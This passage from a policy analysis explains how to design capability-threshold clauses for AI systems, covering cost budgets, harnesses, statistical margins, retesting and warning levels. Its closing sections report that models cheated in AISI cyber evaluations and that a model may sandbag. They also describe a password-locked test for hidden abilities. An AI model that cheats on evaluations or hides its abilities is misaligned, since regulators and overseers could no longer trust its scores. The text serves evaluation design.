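METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers that METR does not endorse as ideal, also has a cost condition. Its cyberattack level covers AI that can carry out attacks for no more than human experts would cost. But the measurable version of that level is a 50% success rate on challenges that take a median expert eight hours, with no cost figure. Cost does appear in the testing instructions, under which developers are meant to run agents until their scores level off or the bill matches a skilled person's pay. In the example, a tester who followed those instructions would stop at $400 and miss the wins at $1,900 and $3,600.

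The clause must also say whether the cap applies to each task or to the average. METR (2026) points out that a fixed budget for every task is a different test from an average budget that the system can distribute according to difficulty. With an average of $4,000, the system could spend $400 on each of nine tasks and $36,400 on the tenth. An average makes sense for automated research because a company would spend its money that way, but a limit on each task is easier to audit.

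### The people and the harness

The clause compares the system with the average expert. If the drafter used the best of three experts instead, the human side would cost $1,200 a task. The equal-cost budget would triple, but the system would also have a higher score to beat, and nobody could predict the number of wins from the table above. The schedule should therefore fix the number of experts, their qualifications and the method of averaging. It should also list the AI tools the experts may use, because an expert who can consult the system under test will seldom lose to it.

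METR (2024) recommends testing a model with the best tools and harness available, and using the highest-scoring version if there are several. Testers improve the harness on practice tasks, then run the real test on different ones. If they instead tried twenty harnesses on the real tasks and kept the best result, they would be rewarding luck. METR called these guidelines "informed and reasoned guesses" because it had not yet run a full evaluation that way.

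The EU's Code of Practice has a similar requirement. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign it must test with methods that match the abilities of likely attackers and the way customers will use the model. Of the eight developers the institute compared in November 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported using such methods, and the other five were marked "Not Mentioned". The Code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that regulators will presume companies following it comply with the AI Act.

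The definition of "an AI system" in the clause also matters, because a product that sends each task to whichever model handles it best is a single system. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test. A system that combines old and new models could therefore beat humans in domains where neither does alone.

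### How many runs, and how clear a win

If any lead counts as a win, luck can trigger a halt. A system exactly as good as the experts would have an even chance of coming out ahead in each domain. Across ten domains, it would have a 38% chance of winning more than five.

Requiring a clear lead can cause the opposite error. Suppose the system's true success rate is 66% in every domain and the experts' is 60%. With 100 tasks per domain and one attempt per side, the usual 95% margin of error is about 13 points. A system that really is better in all ten domains would then cross the threshold in only about one test in a thousand. With 1,000 tasks per domain, the margin shrinks to about 4 points and the chance of crossing rises to 96%. (These figures treat the two sides' results as independent. Giving both the same tasks usually narrows the margin, because they tend to find the same ones hard.)

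The schedule should therefore specify the smallest lead that matters and require enough tasks to detect it, because a strict margin with a small test nearly always favours the developer.

In part of their analysis, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if at least two of its five runs succeeded, to rule out one-off luck. That rule is sensible for work an employer has to rely on. But a model that succeeds on 10% of its runs at each task would pass on only 8% of tasks, and a 10% success rate may be enough for a cyberattack. For domains where a single success causes the harm, the schedule should use the success rate per run and the number of attempts an attacker could make.

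Testers don't always need to complete every planned run. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. On three public benchmarks, it cut the number of runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the estimated scores. The tool requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because a rare success may be what the testers are looking for. The reduction would probably be smaller for a test with few planned runs.

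### Who pays for the test

With 1,000 tasks in each of ten domains and one attempt per task, the human baseline alone costs $4 million. The most the system could spend is:

| Budget per task | 100 tasks per domain | 1,000 tasks per domain |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | $400,000 | $4 million |
| $4,000 | $4 million | $40 million |
| $400,000 | $400 million | $4 billion |

METR (2024) designed an example test protocol for a small team with a few million dollars. That budget would cover the small test at $4,000 a task, but not the larger one. At $400,000 a task, a regulator could afford to run only a sample of the tasks.

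Runs can cost far less than these limits allow. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. The hypothetical expert's $400 would cover about 40 runs at that average.

Developers should cover the cost of testing, since they profit from the systems and can afford it. But a tester hired by the developer has a reason to keep the client happy. It is safer for developers to pay a levy to the regulator, which then chooses and pays the testers.

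ARC Prize takes donations from AI companies and relies on other safeguards. It publishes its donors' names, gives sponsors no say over tests or timing, and bars staff and board members with an interest in a company from decisions about that company's results. Under its testing policy, it also accepts free computing. Under the model clause, free computing would reduce the tester's bill but still count towards B at the normal price, so that a donation could not make a $3,600 run count as free.

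Making participants pay can discourage expensive tests. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* set a limit of $10,000 for submissions and offered to refund up to $2,500, partly to encourage participants to make their programs more efficient. That works for a contest in which everyone wants a high score, but a developer trying to stay below a threshold would welcome a reason to spend less.

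### When to test again

METR's example framework calls for lighter tests each time effective compute (a measure of training that accounts for better algorithms) doubles, after each round of further training, and before a model receives new tools. These are all changes to the model or its tools. The clause lists price cuts separately because a price cut changes neither, yet in the example it raises the system's wins at $400 from four to six.

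The sixth win costs $3,600, so prices have to fall ninefold before the system crosses the threshold at equal cost. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the average rate given earlier, this takes about ten months. A regulator who tests every six months at today's human cost would find no crossing at the first retest and detect it at the second, about two months late. The higher test budget described in the previous section is meant to prevent this delay.

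### A warning first, or a halt at once

A drafter can use both budgets, so that winning more than five domains at $4,000 triggers a warning and winning more than five at $400 triggers the halt. The invented system would trigger the warning today and the halt in about ten months.

The warning needs consequences of its own, which could include monthly tests, stronger protection of the weights and a ban on using the system's output to train a successor. Governments could also use the time to prepare for the halt, since inspectors, chip records and agreements with other countries take months to arrange. If progress stalled or prices stopped falling, governments would have avoided halting training over a system that beats people but costs ten times as much as they do.

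Others would say the first level should trigger the halt. By the time a system beats humans at equal cost, companies can use it everywhere, and halting training won't take it away from them. The warning period also gives the developer time to use the expensive system to build a cheaper one. A ban on this would be hard to enforce inside a company.

The size of this danger depends on how much the developer can spend. At $4,000 a task, $1 billion buys 250,000 expert-days of AI research, about what 1,000 researchers do in a year. Human researchers would do the same work for $100 million, if the developer could find another 1,000. A large laboratory that added this many researchers would move faster, though perhaps not dramatically. After the tenfold price fall, the same $1 billion would buy the work of 10,000 researchers, more than almost any company could recruit.

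The answer should therefore depend on which domains the system wins, as it does under the mixed rule. A high-cost result should trigger the halt if the system wins at AI research, and otherwise serve as a warning. The invented system wins at AI research at a cost of $1,900, so training would stop now.

A drafter who prefers this stricter design still needs an earlier warning, and can get one by moving both levels up. The halt would come at $4,000 and the warning at $400,000, with testers trying only a few tasks per domain at the higher budget. This would produce more false alarms. A sample that small can't establish a clear lead, so a warning should lead to little beyond further testing.

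### How developers and testers can get it wrong

A developer who wants to avoid a halt has reason to make the system look weak or expensive, and can do so without faking any result.

The simplest way is to publish only low-budget scores. At $400, the report would show four wins but not the fifth and sixth. When AISI raised the token limit in its cybersecurity tests from 2.5 million to 50 million, the length of task that the best models completed 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14. Readers can suspect this problem when a report leaves out the budget, gives a single score instead of a curve, or shows a curve that is still rising at the end. Any omission needs an explanation, such as the one ARC Prize gives when it doesn't publish a model's result at a particular reasoning level.

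Pricing can also change the result. If the developer doubled its prices, the data analysis win would cost $700 and the cybersecurity win $7,200. The system would drop from four wins to three at the $400 limit and from six to five at the $4,000 limit, so it would no longer cross the threshold under either rule. Customers would object to higher prices, but the developer could keep the public price high and give them private discounts. Testers can look for a higher bill for the same number of tokens. They should compare the public price with what large customers pay and with the cost of renting the chips, then use the lowest of the three.

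A withheld harness is harder to spot, because an outsider sees only an unimpressive score. In its 2024 guidelines, METR asks testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. A second team can check this later by trying to beat the score. Under METR's example framework, developers tell their testers whether the model is much more capable with some undisclosed tool or setting. The clause should require the developer to sign its answer, with a penalty if the answer proves false.

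A harness can lower a model's score without anyone intending it. OpenAI says the ARC Prize games were not the first public benchmark on which a generic harness discarded its model's reasoning and lowered the score. It discovered the problem only after investigating surprisingly poor results. Comparisons can also overstate a model's advantage. The Next Web reports that people widely compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses.

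Testers can also set the budget too low, which isn't the developer's fault. At $10 a task, the invented system would win only translation. In a real test by AISI, no model completed a simulated network attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The sign of this error is that a large share of runs end because the money ran out. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it sets by checking whether a model keeps solving harder tasks as it gets more compute. If a test's budget was below that minimum, the regulator could declare the test invalid instead of recording a loss for the AI.

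Discarded runs deserve the same suspicion. Testers sometimes have to repeat a run because the software crashed. Fixing real faults should normally help the model, so METR treats a significantly lower score after such fixes as evidence of gaming. Publishing every run, including the discarded ones, lets others check for this.

AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some recorded wins may be false, and testers have to check how the system reached its answers. A model might also perform below its actual ability. METR suggests trying the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, one trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. If the testers don't discover the hidden ability, a low score from the same procedure is poor evidence that a system is below the threshold.
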